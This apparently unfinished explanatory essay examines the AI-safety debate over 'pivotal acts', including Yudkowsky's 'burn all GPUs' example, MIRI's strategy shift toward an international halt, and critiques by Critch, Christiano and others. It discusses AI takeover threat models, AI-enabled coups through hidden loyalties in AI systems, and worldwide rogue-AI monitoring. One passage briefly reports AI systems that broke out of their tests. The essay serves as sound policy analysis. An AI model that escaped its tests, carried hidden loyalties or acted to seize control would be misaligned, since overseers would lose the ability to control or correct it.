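Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome, a black ace is a catastrophe, and the game ends at the first ace. If one ace in ten is red, the chance of a good outcome is 10 per cent, however slowly anyone deals. A card that raised the share of red aces to 90 per cent would be pivotal, while one that raised it from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

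Delay alone therefore doesn't count, and the LessWrong post objects to using the term for anything that holds up AGI for a few years or decades. But delay can count if people use the time well. To take an invented example, suppose the deck has ten aces, one of them red, and each year of alignment research turns one black ace red. An eight-year pause with this research would raise the chance of a good outcome from 10 to 90 per cent. Without the research, the chance would stay at 10 per cent.

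Yudkowsky applied the distinction in November 2021, when a reader suggested that destroying every chip factory would be a pivotal act. Yudkowsky answered that it would be big but not pivotal, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation, or better algorithms would let them build AGI on old chips. The reader replied that ten extra years would matter enormously to anyone who expected a catastrophe within two years.

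Until that month, "pivotal" had also covered catastrophes. Arbital then narrowed the term to good events because researchers kept needing a name for actions that would secure a good outcome.

Arbital's examples of pivotal acts include making people far more intelligent than anyone alive today, and using a limited AI to prevent hostile superintelligences. Another is to have the AI copy fifty researchers' minds into computers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies could do a century of research in less than four days, so they would no longer have to hurry, though they might still fail to solve alignment.

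Arbital's examples were meant to help identify a pivotal act that an AI could perform without having many other dangerous abilities, so that developers could build that AI and nothing stronger. Making an AI safe is trivial if it doesn't have to do anything pivotal, as with Google Maps, which is already safe.

### MIRI's strategy in 2017

In an appeal for donations, MIRI (2017) described a similar route without using the word "pivotal". MIRI started from a good long-term future and worked backwards, asking at each stage what would most likely have come just before.

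MIRI expected irreversible decisions made in a hurry to go catastrophically wrong, so people would first need a long, stable period to work out what kind of future they wanted. This stable period could not begin until the acute risk period ended. Ending the acute risk period would require new technology, and the most likely way to get it soon enough was to have an AGI carry out a fairly small set of scientific and engineering tasks. MIRI wanted this AGI to have only the abilities those tasks required, because each further ability would make it harder to align.

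The AGI would come from a project with good security, trustworthy leaders, a detailed understanding of how its system worked, and enough of a lead to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI did not believe any such project existed.

*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that this described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, not MIRI's own plan to build AGI, as some readers had thought. By "minimal aligned AGI", MIRI meant AGI with as few abilities and as much work on alignment as possible, but others misread it as AGI with a minimum of alignment.

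### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the argument in June 2022, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. The third to ninth points of MIRI's copy contain most of the argument, and the table arranges them as five steps.

| Step | What kind of claim it is | If every important actor could agree to stop, and kept to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The world cannot simply decide not to build AGI. | Empirical: it depends on chips, algorithms and politics. | False |
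| 2. Building a weak, safe system does not stop others from building a dangerous one. | Empirical, and hard to dispute | True, but the agreement would stop them instead |
| 3. So somebody must do something that prevents every other dangerous AGI. | Follows from the claims above, if one such AGI is enough for an irrecoverable catastrophe and no defence would stop it | The agreement itself would do this |
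| 4. Any AI that can do this is powerful enough to be dangerous. | Empirical: it depends on how hard the task is and how AI abilities develop. | Possibly true, but nobody would need the AI for this purpose |
| 5. So its developers must align it on the first critical try. | Follows from the need for such an AI, if a failure would kill everyone | Nobody would have to make the attempt until they were ready |

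Yudkowsky argues that the world cannot just decide against AGI, mostly because others would soon catch up with the leading actor. He expects that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by ever weaker actors with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power. Elsewhere in the essay he puts the gap at six months or three years, so these figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. He thinks restraint among the powerful would remove the time limit, rather than just postpone it, only if progress in hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. In 2022 he saw no way for everyone to hold back.

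To show why weak systems are not enough, he points out that a sponge is very safe. Building one would not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. (He uses that laboratory as his standard example of a rival because its leaders openly dismissed talk of AGI safety.)

Soares applies the same reasoning to what a "safe" AGI must be able to do. He accepts Yudkowsky's lenient standard, which is no worse than an even chance of killing over a billion people. But he insists that the AGI must also be capable of ending the acute risk period, since anyone can meet the standard by building something useless. He thinks that developers who managed both would have solved most of the alignment problem and could easily reduce the danger much further. He compares this to a randomised computation that gives the right answer 51 per cent of the time, which engineers can usually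 make far more reliable. The comparison is loose, because one standard way to improve such a computation is to run it many times and take the majority answer, and nobody could deploy an AGI many times if the first failure were fatal.

The argument also depends on the claim that safe AI systems could not reliably contain dangerous ones, which Yudkowsky doesn't number separately. If they could, as some of the people discussed earlier hope, nobody would have to prevent every dangerous AGI from existing. Someone who thinks defenders have the advantage can therefore accept that the world will not refrain from building AGI and still reject the need for a pivotal act.

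Yudkowsky's "first critical try" is the first time anyone runs a system intelligent enough to kill everybody if it is not aligned. If each new version of an alignment method had an independent 30 per cent chance of working, a team with ten tries would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 30 per cent for a single try. Researchers can experiment on weaker systems first, though Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear only at the dangerous level of intelligence. He thinks a deadline with unlimited retries, or a single try with unlimited time, would be an extraordinarily hard challenge by historical standards, and he is pessimistic because researchers face both a deadline and a single try.

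### Why he talks about burning GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips developers use to train most AI systems. In his example, an AGI designs microscopic machines that spread through the open air, find the chips and melt them.

He does not advocate this, and calls it "a mild overestimate" of how powerful an act would have to be. If it were the least powerful act that worked, he says, he could not disown it. The machines would have to find their way around the whole planet without hurting people or damaging vital infrastructure, which would make them needlessly hard to align. He uses the example to test proposed alignment methods, asking how each would apply to a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. Often the system in the proposal could not do anything so powerful, or the method would not work on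 one that could.

Burning the chips once would not be enough, since people could make more. Yudkowsky counts the act as pivotal only if the machines also prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU until somebody decides to lift the restriction. His most famous example of a pivotal act would therefore begin worldwide enforcement with no fixed end.

The example also let him be open about how frightening such an intervention would be. He believes that every known pivotal act is outside the Overton window, the range of policies people will publicly consider. Because his example was unrealistic, he could discuss the scale of what was needed and still give horrified listeners a true reason why nobody should do that particular act. One reader found that it made clear the discussion was theoretical. Another doubted that it had ever reassured anybody, since he admitted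 to having something equally extreme in mind. He did not say what the easier act was, so readers could not check whether it really required an AI powerful enough to be dangerous.

Yudkowsky also expected a political problem even if somebody solved alignment, because he could not see the owner of any leading AI company, or its government, knowingly going along with a pivotal act. He did not know how to solve this problem, but he thought it looked much less impossible than alignment. He could much more easily imagine Demis Hassabis forming a secret team, or making an emergency pact with Singapore, than imagine how anyone would safely align the AI that carried out the act. A reader objected that larger countries would be strongly tempted to seize the AI from a small one.

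### Could a weaker AI do it?

It would be much safer to end the danger with an AI too weak to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky claims that no such weak pivotal act exists. To be one, an act would have to meet three conditions:

- The AI is safe simply because it is weak.
- The act prevents every other AGI from destroying the world.
- People cannot already perform the act without waiting for the AI.

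He argues that nothing should meet all three because people cannot end the danger today, when their opponents do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as they are. An AI that changed this would have to think of things that people were not close to working out, and he doubts that such an AI would be weak. His example of an act that is too weak is releasing GPT-4 on Twitter to give scientifically literate arguments about everything. That might improve public debate, but it would not stop Facebook's laboratory, or an open-source project a year later.

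Yudkowsky argues against hoping for an AI that is brilliant at one pivotal task and harmless otherwise. He says the best methods of solving problems carry over to other problems, just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Training would also be difficult. A developer could not let an AI fail a thousand times at burning the world's GPUs, because people would notice. The AI would have to learn its skills somewhere safe and cheap and then apply them in a very different situation, and its alignment would have to hold there too.

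These are good reasons for doubt, but they are not proof. Much of the case rests on people having looked for a weak pivotal act and not found one. AI abilities are also uneven. The agents that found new training methods in August 2026 outperformed human researchers at one valuable task without obviously being able to take over the world. Their work would not be a weak pivotal act, because a rival could ignore the methods. One reader proposed using AI in small steps to do safety research and set up regulators and monitoring. By Yudkowsky's standard, this proposal had the same weakness, because none of those measures would prevent every dangerous AGI on its own. But his argument does much less to show that they would fail in combination.

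### Three meanings of the term

People use "pivotal act" in at least three senses. In the broadest sense, a pivotal act is any event that ends the acute risk period. A narrower sense requires that a small group end it through a discrete step. The narrowest sense also requires that the group use AGI to carry out that step.

| Event | Ends the acute risk period | Is a discrete step by a small group | Uses AGI |
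|---|---|---|---|
| A worldwide ban on dangerous AI that lasts for as long as necessary | Yes | No | No |
| A small team invents a way to block all dangerous projects without using AGI | Yes | Yes | No |
| One company's AGI destroys the world's GPUs and prevents anyone from replacing them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Arbital's definition differs from each of these. It includes copying researchers' minds into computers, which would greatly improve the odds without ending the danger. But it treats a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as only a "borderline" case, although such a government might end the acute risk period.

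How much the argument proves depends on which meaning is used. If the world will not refrain from building AGI and defence will not work, something has to end the danger. Almost anyone who accepts the danger could agree to that, and whether a plan would end it is a useful test. One commenter on the LessWrong post wrote that many vague plans sound helpful but would not end the acute risk period, even in combination. The further conclusion that a small group has to act alone requires more premises. Yudkowsky adds that the act must happen while only one or a few actors have AGI, and that everyone else cannot be persuaded to stop.

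### Why MIRI now wants a halt

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and now advocates an international agreement to halt development of AI more intelligent than people. The release of ChatGPT and other events of the preceding year had made the public and policymakers much more willing to discuss human extinction. MIRI thought opinion would have to shift further, but it saw "a glimmer of hope" that governments might act.

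Yudkowsky called for a shutdown the same year. He wanted governments to close the large computer clusters used for AI, track every GPU sold, and limit the computing power that anyone could use for training, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. The limit would fall over time to compensate for better algorithms. He had warned in *AGI Ruin* that improving algorithms would let weaker and weaker actors build AGI even if the leading developers held back.

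The change mainly affects the claim that the world cannot decide not to build AGI. Yudkowsky had already said that a complete stop to hardware and software progress everywhere would make that claim false. MIRI now wants governments to attempt roughly this kind of stop. In an earlier discussion of Soares's standard for a safe AGI, one defender of pivotal acts had listed three ways to keep AGI from spreading: a lasting global ban using present technology, early AGI, or some other new technology. The defender considered the ban impossible and the other two promising. MIRI now in effect ranks the ban first, though this doesn't mean it expects a ban to succeed.

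MIRI's call for a halt is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim about weak pivotal acts, because that claim concerns acts that require AI, and governments could agree to stop without using AI. The call also does not show that MIRI has become more hopeful about alignment. MIRI would have much less reason to ask all developers to stop if it expected them to align a dangerous system on the first critical try.

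MIRI's aim also resembles its 2017 aim. When it explained the new strategy, it still spoke of a large project to end the acute risk period. A long enough halt could provide the stable period that MIRI once expected an AGI project to make possible. But if governments lifted the halt before anyone had solved alignment, or if a hidden project survived it, developers would again face the choice that Yudkowsky described in 2022.

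## What are the objections to the pivotal-act framing, and how good are the replies?

Most of Yudkowsky's critics agree that something has to end the acute risk period. They object to the idea that a small group should end it in one step, and some think the idea is harmful even if nobody acts on it. Much of the argument took place on internet forums in 2022, and several of the best replies are comments under the posts they answer.

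### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, thinks the pivotal-act framing assumes that there is no other way to keep people from deploying an unaligned AGI. She traces this assumption to MIRI's pessimism about whether developers could agree to slow down or follow common safety standards. Anyone who starts by ruling out such agreement will conclude that a small group has to act alone. Krakovna is more hopeful, especially about co-operation between Western AI companies. She also regards using one's own AGI to stop all the others as very risky.

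Her colleagues had similar doubts. In 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their own opinions, not the company's, on each point in *AGI Ruin*. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists the sixth point, that a pivotal act is necessary, among the four they disagreed with most. According to the summary, the acute risk period does have to end, but not necessarily through a discrete, unilateral action by a few actors. Five written comments give reasons.

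| Rating of the claim that a pivotal act is necessary | Reason |
|---|---|
| Mostly agree | But "act" sounds like a single fast move, and a strategy that people can understand and carry out at human speed is probably enough. |
| Unclear | Somebody has to end the acute risk period, but people could do it instead of an AGI. |
| Unclear | The framing is unattractive and seems tied up with whether people can co-operate. |
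| Disagree | This applies if the term means a discrete, powerful action that transforms the situation, as opposed to anything that ends the acute risk period. |
| Strongly disagree | An AGI would do more good by helping people to strengthen restrictions, explain the risks, improve regulation or advance alignment. |

The respondent who disagreed most strongly thought Yudkowsky had the politics backwards. Yudkowsky pictures a tiny group taking responsibility for saving the world. The respondent expected a tiny group to want a tremendously ambitious and dangerous AGI, while most of the world would prefer many limited systems.

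The survey is weak evidence about who is right. It covers eight people at one company, which is one of the companies a pivotal act would shut down. The team also admits that its rating scale was flawed, because people often agreed with a statement but not with what it implied about the danger, and they had only one score for both. Some rated Yudkowsky's original wording, and others rated a short summary. The written comments are more useful than the ratings, since at least three of the five accept the need to end the danger and object only to doing so in a single step.

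Defenders of pivotal acts can reply that they reached their conclusion by argument. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *the thing where it keeps being literally him doing this stuff*, one defender points out that many people who worry about AI already expected several groups to deploy AGI, and at least one of them to destroy the world. The defender says these people had avoided the obvious next thought, that one of the first groups must find a fast way to stop AGI from spreading.

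This answers part of the objection. Yudkowsky does argue that the world cannot hold back, chiefly because weaker and weaker actors will catch up. But the defender's "next thought" also assumes that governments will fail to act. If AGI must not spread, somebody has to stop it, but that could be a group of governments acting before anyone has AGI, rather than the first group to build it. Of the four DeepMind respondents who commented on the claim that the world cannot refrain from building AGI, three were unsure and one mostly disagreed. One of the unsure respondents thought that co-operation among Western laboratories alone might be enough to end the acute risk period, or at least to buy time.

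So the argument isn't circular, but it has little force for anyone who doesn't share MIRI's view of politics. MIRI itself now favours an international halt, which makes it harder to treat that view as settled.

### Does planning such an act do harm by itself?

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch thinks that planning a pivotal act would do harm long before anybody had an AGI. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he imagines an institution that plans to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. Force here includes hacking rivals' computers, destroying their hardware with tiny robots, turning the public against them with AI-generated media campaigns, and threatening to do such things unless they stop.

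Rivals would probably hear of the plan, if only from former employees. They would then have reason to fear for their property, and even their safety, since a raid on their hardware could go wrong. That would make them more desperate to get AGI first. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues described earlier, greater enmity raises the chance of disaster.

The institution would also have to recruit people who could tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other organisations would be reluctant to work with them. As the staff grew, they would start to suspect newcomers with different opinions of disloyalty to the plan. Critch adds in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that the chief executive would have to worry about employees who are willing to override other people's rights for the greater good, because one of them might leave with the AGI on a thumb drive and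 use it against the company. If the institution built a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before rivals could defend themselves, which would leave little time to check it.

One reader replied that companies already have more than enough reasons to race, so a plan for a pivotal act would add little to the pressure. Another argued that a norm against such acts would restrain only people who care about norms, since anyone who wants to seize power can do so regardless. This reader added that well-meaning teams would have no need to race each other, because they should be equally happy for any of them to succeed first, but admitted to using "good" and "bad" very simplistically. Real teams would have to trust each other's intentions and alignment methods, and Critch expects them to race partly because each wants to use its own methods.

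The researcher John Wentworth made a more serious reply. He accepted that the intention would cause problems, but complained that Critch had only listed them. He said Critch needed to compare aiming for a unilateral act with aiming for one that many governments carry out together. Wentworth thought the unilateral aim made success more likely "by multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how other people would react.

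That claim is extreme. Two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100, and no probability can exceed 100 per cent, so the claim can be true only if joint action has a chance of 1 per cent or less. But Wentworth is right that somebody has to make the comparison. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 30 per cent if nobody plans a pivotal act. A laboratory's plan frightens its rivals and raises this to 33 per cent, unless the act succeeds and removes the danger completely. The plan then lowers the overall risk only if the act has more than about a 9.1 per cent chance of succeeding. If the plan instead raises the chance of a catastrophe from 90 to 93 per cent, the threshold falls to about 3.2 per cent.

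The more pessimistic people are, the more easily they can justify the plan, even if they agree with Critch about how much harm it does. The example favors the plan because it assumes that a failed attempt adds no danger. An unaligned AGI in the middle of a worldwide attack on computer hardware could do a great deal of damage.

Nobody has measured the harm that Critch describes. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously advocated pivotal acts, and others who joked about them ambiguously, but in 2022 he found that the leading laboratories did not seem to share the idea. His account of how rivals and employees would react is plausible enough to be a strong reason for a laboratory not to adopt such a plan, but it is a weaker reason not to discuss one. Rob Bensinger, who defends the concept, argued that even someone who sees only a 10 per cent chance that a pivotal act will be necessary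 should want people to have thought about it carefully, so that nobody rushes into one at the last minute.

### Could many institutions do it together?

Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that somebody will eventually build an unsafe one if the world lets every project continue. He denies that the first group to build a safe AGI must therefore destroy other groups' hardware. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities long before it has AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

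He agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. But he disagrees that AGI developers should be the people planning to build that capability.

Wentworth answered with the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Regulators had plenty of ideas and scientists had given frightening demonstrations, but the world had not banned it. He thought this should be a much easier case than AI, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and no vast industry depends on the research. Yudkowsky called Critch's hope "a fairytale" about a better world and challenged him to get gain-of-function research banned first. Critch replied that, as an outside observer, he might bet on Yudkowsky's side, but he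 didn't think it was productive to give up on mainstream institutions.

In June 2022, two months after his first post, Critch published a fuller alternative, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He separates a pivotal outcome, which is a world on a much safer course, from how people reach it. In a pivotal process, many institutions each bring about part of the outcome. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices stands ready to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents, using non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the devices and various states chose to install them.

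Critch does not predict that the process will succeed, but he thinks it would be safer because people could introduce it piece by piece. He also thinks it would be easier in practice, despite the extra co-ordination, because no single group would alarm everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded mild only because Critch had left the enforcement vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He also asked whether they would use drones to kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. He said that until Critch gave more detail, nobody could tell whether his proposal was any less frightening than burning all GPUs.

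Other readers tried to supply some of that detail. One, who had worked on hardware and software systems, thought people could protect the monitoring network from hackers better than Yudkowsky implied. Separate machines would inspect internet traffic and send encrypted alerts, in a fixed format, to a central computer with no other connection to the outside. A person would review each alert. This reader was more worried that the detection program would be wrong, and wondered whether the system would fire into China or Russia if it located a suspected AI there.

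In reply, another reader listed four possibilities:

- The program is imprecise and quick to act, so it shuts down harmless computers everywhere.
- The program is imprecise and slow to act, so a rogue AI can escape notice.
- The program is precise and never needs an update, so somebody must have solved a very hard problem once and for all.
- The program stays precise through constant updates, so an attacker can target the people who write them.

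The first of these could arise even with an extremely accurate program. If it checked 100 million computers every day and made only one mistake per billion checks, it would raise about 37 false alarms a year. Any one of them could lead to a strike on a hospital or a bank.

Yudkowsky therefore seems right about this example. An outcome that requires worldwide monitoring and the destruction of suspicious equipment is frightening however many institutions help to build it. But he does not show that the number of institutions is irrelevant. A government that agrees to host these devices can bargain over the rules and inspect the equipment, which it could not do if a company installed them in secret. Countries that refuse would face coercion in both cases, though a broad agreement might leave fewer of them.

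Critch's argument also has a gap, because he asks readers to assume that the immune system would make the world safe. He does this to focus on how people reach an outcome rather than which outcome they need. One commenter objected that the two questions are hard to separate, since many institutions may be able to achieve different outcomes than one group with an AGI. If no joint process leads to a safe enough outcome, it doesn't help that joint processes are generally less dangerous.

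Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but did not want people to consider only those. He expected something fairly local and discrete to be necessary. He also feared plans with many steps and participants would hide their own flaws, and that committees would delay the careful projects while careless ones went ahead. He distinguished between a policy that is unlikely to cause harm and a policy after which harm is unlikely to occur. For example, when American regulators blocked tests for COVID-19 early in the pandemic, they prevented harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did far more damage.

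Events have since moved somewhat in Critch's favour. About a year after his original comment, Wentworth wrote that he should probably lose some credit for it, because the world had moved marginally closer to governments stopping work on more capable AI, though he did not expect a ban. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race by themselves, and were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. This is roughly what Critch hoped developers would do, and very different from planning to shut their rivals down, but it does not show that anyone will impose the restraint.

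### Layers instead of heroism

Some critics think the idea of a pivotal act misrepresents how people make complicated things safe. One challenged readers to name a single pivotal act in the past three billion years. He compared the problem to a nuclear power station, whose engineers intervene at many points where something could go wrong and add layers of defence so that one failure does not lead to the next. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down safely, but most of a power station's safety does not come from heroism, and he expected the same of AI.

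The definition does exclude many useful measures. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the same side of the argument gave the example of a process with an 80 per cent chance each year of persuading 20 per cent of AI developers to take safety seriously. If this applies each year to the developers who are still careless, an average of 16 per cent of them change their minds annually, and about 17 per cent of the original group remain careless after ten years. If there were ten careless developers at the start, each with an independent 2 per cent risk of catastrophe per year, the combined risk would fall from 18 per cent a year to between 3 and 4 per cent. Despite this large improvement, the process would not be a pivotal act, because the danger continues.

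Bensinger replied that a general rule about how complex systems improve cannot settle a particular case. If AI is an exception, people who rely on the rule will get no warning. AGI would be something new in history, so the absence of earlier pivotal acts is weak evidence about whether this situation needs one. He thought humanity would die unless somebody used new technology to stop AGI from spreading.

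The comparison with a power station also has a weakness that is missing from the reply. The owner of a power station controls every layer of its defences, and a regulator can close it. Nobody controls every AI developer, and the careless ones are the least likely to install the layers. A misaligned AI might also look for gaps in the defences, which a reactor does not do.

But people can also build layers of defence around the careless developers. If three independent defences each stopped nine attempts in ten, only one attempt in a thousand would get through. By the earlier calculation, the world could then face one serious attempt a year and keep the risk at 1 per cent per decade. Real defences might share a flaw, however. The critics are probably right about where most safety will come from, unless one failure at one careless laboratory can defeat all the layers at once. If it can, Bensinger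 is right that the general rule would not help.

### Who could be trusted with that much power?

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, points out that many of Yudkowsky's examples of pivotal acts involve a laboratory gaining overwhelming power but using it only for a limited purpose, such as restricting access to powerful computers. The same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order. Existing states would correctly see that power as a threat to their existence, and Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond.

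A reader of Critch's first post asked what the team would do after melting the chips. The reader argued that every government would regard the team as an enemy and would rebuild the factories unless the team could hold off the world's armed forces. If it could, it would then have to govern, or control the people who did. A defender suggested that the AGI might avoid a war through propaganda, or by releasing tiny chip-destroying machines that were almost impossible to eradicate. The reader answered that propaganda on that scale would itself be a takeover, and that people would find ways round the machines' definition of a chip.

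This worry applies even to a team that starts without bad intentions. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. It concentrates on systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, abilities that a team would probably need for a pivotal act. Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, thinks the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

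In the past, even dictators needed soldiers and civil servants, who could refuse to obey. The report identifies three ways in which AI could remove this protection:

1. An institution's leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them.
2. Somebody could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people then use. As a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains, a few compromised systems could be the source of an entire AI workforce.
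3. A few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous abilities.

A team preparing a pivotal act would need at least some of these conditions. It would want an AI that followed the team's instructions against the wishes of governments, and it would have to keep everyone else from getting access to that AI.

The danger could grow quickly even from a small lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that if growth is faster than exponential, a group with a slight lead pulls further ahead in proportion, even when its rivals follow the same growth curve. To take an invented example, suppose a group's capacity is 1 divided by the number of years left until some date, and a rival follows the same curve six months behind. The leader has 1.05 times the rival's capacity with ten years left, 1.5 times with one year left, and six times with about five weeks left. Under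 steady exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same. Real growth would meet physical limits before the date arrived, but by then one group might already have a decisive advantage.

A company might also gain such power without planning to. Stix and colleagues warn that a government could come to depend on a company's internal systems for critical strategic work. They add that an insider, or a thief who obtained the systems, could use them to stage a coup. A pivotal-act project would therefore have to guard against its own employees and intelligence services, as well as its leaders' ambitions.

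The usual defence is that the alternative may be extinction. Defenders argue that somebody will eventually have this power, and that a careful group using it once, for a narrow purpose, would be better than waiting for an ambitious or careless group to get it. MIRI's old strategy also called for trustworthy leaders and an AGI with as few abilities as possible, which would limit what those leaders could do with it. Yudkowsky takes the danger of tyranny seriously, as his questions to Critch about drones and dictatorship show.

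If extinction is the alternative, this is a strong argument. But it offers no way to check that the leaders are trustworthy or that they will stop after one act. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several other parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. These safeguards would make a secret pivotal act almost impossible, so a project that wanted to keep that option would have to refuse them, and outsiders could not tell it apart from a project preparing a coup.

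Acting in secret could also make a takeover by the AI itself more likely. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people attempting such a coup have to trust their AI to seize power for them and cannot easily use other people to control it. The same would be true of a small team carrying out a pivotal act. This objection has the weakest replies of all, and it would apply even if the team had solved alignment.

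### Do small steps work only if progress is gradual?

Christiano agrees with much of Yudkowsky's pessimism. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that keeping everyone from building it would be very difficult politically. But he calls the notion of a pivotal act misguided, because aligned AI can reduce the danger in many smaller ways. It can advance alignment research and produce convincing demonstrations of the risk. It can also use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities, such as badly protected computers, that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

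Suppose, as an invented example, that the risk of a catastrophe starts at 10 per cent a year and that many such measures together halve it every year. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is then about 19 per cent, or about 29 per cent if the measures cut the yearly risk by only 30 per cent each year. Both figures are alarming, but they are far below the near certainty of a catastrophe if the risk stayed at 10 per cent a year for ever, and no single measure has to be decisive.

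Defenders of pivotal acts reply that this works only if AI improves gradually. In the example, if faster AI progress doubled the danger every year while the measures halved it, the risk would stay at 10 per cent a year and reach 65 per cent over a decade. If AI went from modest to overwhelming ability within a few weeks, the measures would have no time to accumulate. Whoever had the first such system would face no comparable rival, and how they used it might determine the outcome.

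Christiano expects AI to become better at research more gradually, so that by the time a system could design microscopic machines to overpower humanity, earlier systems would already have transformed science or caused more ordinary disasters. He also thinks that systems able to double the speed of AI research should be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He says that he states most of these disagreements without argument. He still thinks the time between AI having a large impact and an unrecognisably different world is likely to be only years, with a real chance that it will be months.

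Gradual progress alone would not be enough for Christiano's case. AI also has to become useful for reducing the danger before it becomes able to cause an irrecoverable catastrophe. If the dangerous abilities came first, gradual progress would only give people warning of them.

The evidence from 2026 mildly favours Christiano on this point. AI agents found useful alignment methods in the August experiment, and Mythos Preview helped companies repair their software, while the systems that broke out of their tests in July were still weak enough for people to shut down. Some useful abilities have therefore arrived before the worst dangers. But finding ways to train a model against known failures is much easier than keeping every reckless developer in the world from building a dangerous system, so AI that helps with the first task may still fail at the second.

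Christiano also questions the political judgement behind the argument. He agrees that strict limits on AI would be an unusual success by historical standards. But Yudkowsky prefers a route that he himself says will very probably end with the AI destroying the world, and Christiano thinks only extreme confidence about how governments behave could justify that preference. He does not think Yudkowsky knows enough about government to be that confident. This criticism applies less to Yudkowsky and MIRI since they began to call for a halt, but it still applies to anyone who dismisses agreements as impossible.

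### Words, facts and permission

Some of these disputes would disappear if people chose different words. Others depend on how AI and politics will develop, and a few would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

| Dispute | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is a lasting worldwide ban a pivotal act? | Words | Each side stating which sense of the term it means |
| Can governments restrain every dangerous project? | Fact | Attempts to negotiate and enforce limits |
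| Would a laboratory's plan to act alone speed up the race? | Fact | Evidence of how rivals respond to threats, though a secret plan would be hard to study |
| Will AI be able to reduce the danger before it can cause a catastrophe? | Fact | Tests of each new generation of systems |
| May a private group destroy other people's property to prevent extinction? | Permissibility | Moral and legal argument, since no experiment could answer it |
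| Who may control the means of enforcement? | Permissibility | Agreement on who has the authority, and on how others can hold them to account |

Some of the disagreement in the DeepMind survey is over the term "pivotal act". People who agreed that the danger must end gave different ratings to the claim that a pivotal act is necessary. One critic suggested that people stop using the term. Another researcher prefers "AI defence system", which leaves open who builds it and how.

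Changing the terminology would not settle the factual disagreement. Bensinger thought that if anything saved the future, there was about a 2 to 5 per cent chance that it would be a pivotal process. His opponent in the discussion under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* gave almost the same figure for pivotal acts of the kind people on the forum usually imagine. Each thought the other's preferred route was unlikely to work, and neither had data that could change the other's mind much.

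The question of permission is hardest when the factual pessimists are right. Wentworth noted that somebody could consider a unilateral act so bad that avoiding it would justify a much higher chance of extinction. He suspected that few opponents believe this, and that most think acting alone would not reduce the risk much more than acting together. If so, their moral objection depends partly on their optimism about politics, and they would have to reconsider it if they lost that optimism.

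Advance consent might make the choice less stark. One reader of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* imagined a contract in which developers agree to stop their projects if the creators of the first AGI ask, and the creators promise to treat them well in return. The creators would then need force only against the few who refused to sign. But the contract would leave out everyone who does not develop AI, and it would reward whoever finished first.

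Another reader proposed that a laboratory with a safe AGI should first try to persuade the world's governments to act, and shut down other projects itself only if persuasion failed. The reader conceded that this could easily turn into the unilateral plan, since the laboratory would decide when persuasion had failed. Governments that knew about the backup plan would also be negotiating under a threat, and Critch counts threatening others until they agree as a use of force.

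## When should a careful developer deploy, wait or stop?

A developer that would never attempt a pivotal act still has to decide whether to deploy its own system, wait or stop. Karnofsky compares this choice to racing through a minefield. He uses "action risk" for the danger from the developer's own system, and "inaction risk" for the danger from someone less careful while the developer waits. A month of waiting can reduce action risk if the developer spends it on safety, but it also gives rivals another month to catch up.

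The balance between action risk and inaction risk depends on the developer's lead. A company can be slow if it is two years ahead of its rivals, but not if it is three weeks ahead. Shutting down would remove the developer's action risk entirely, but the inaction risk would remain, and the developer would have no system of its own to help with defence.

### Magma and the monitoring agency

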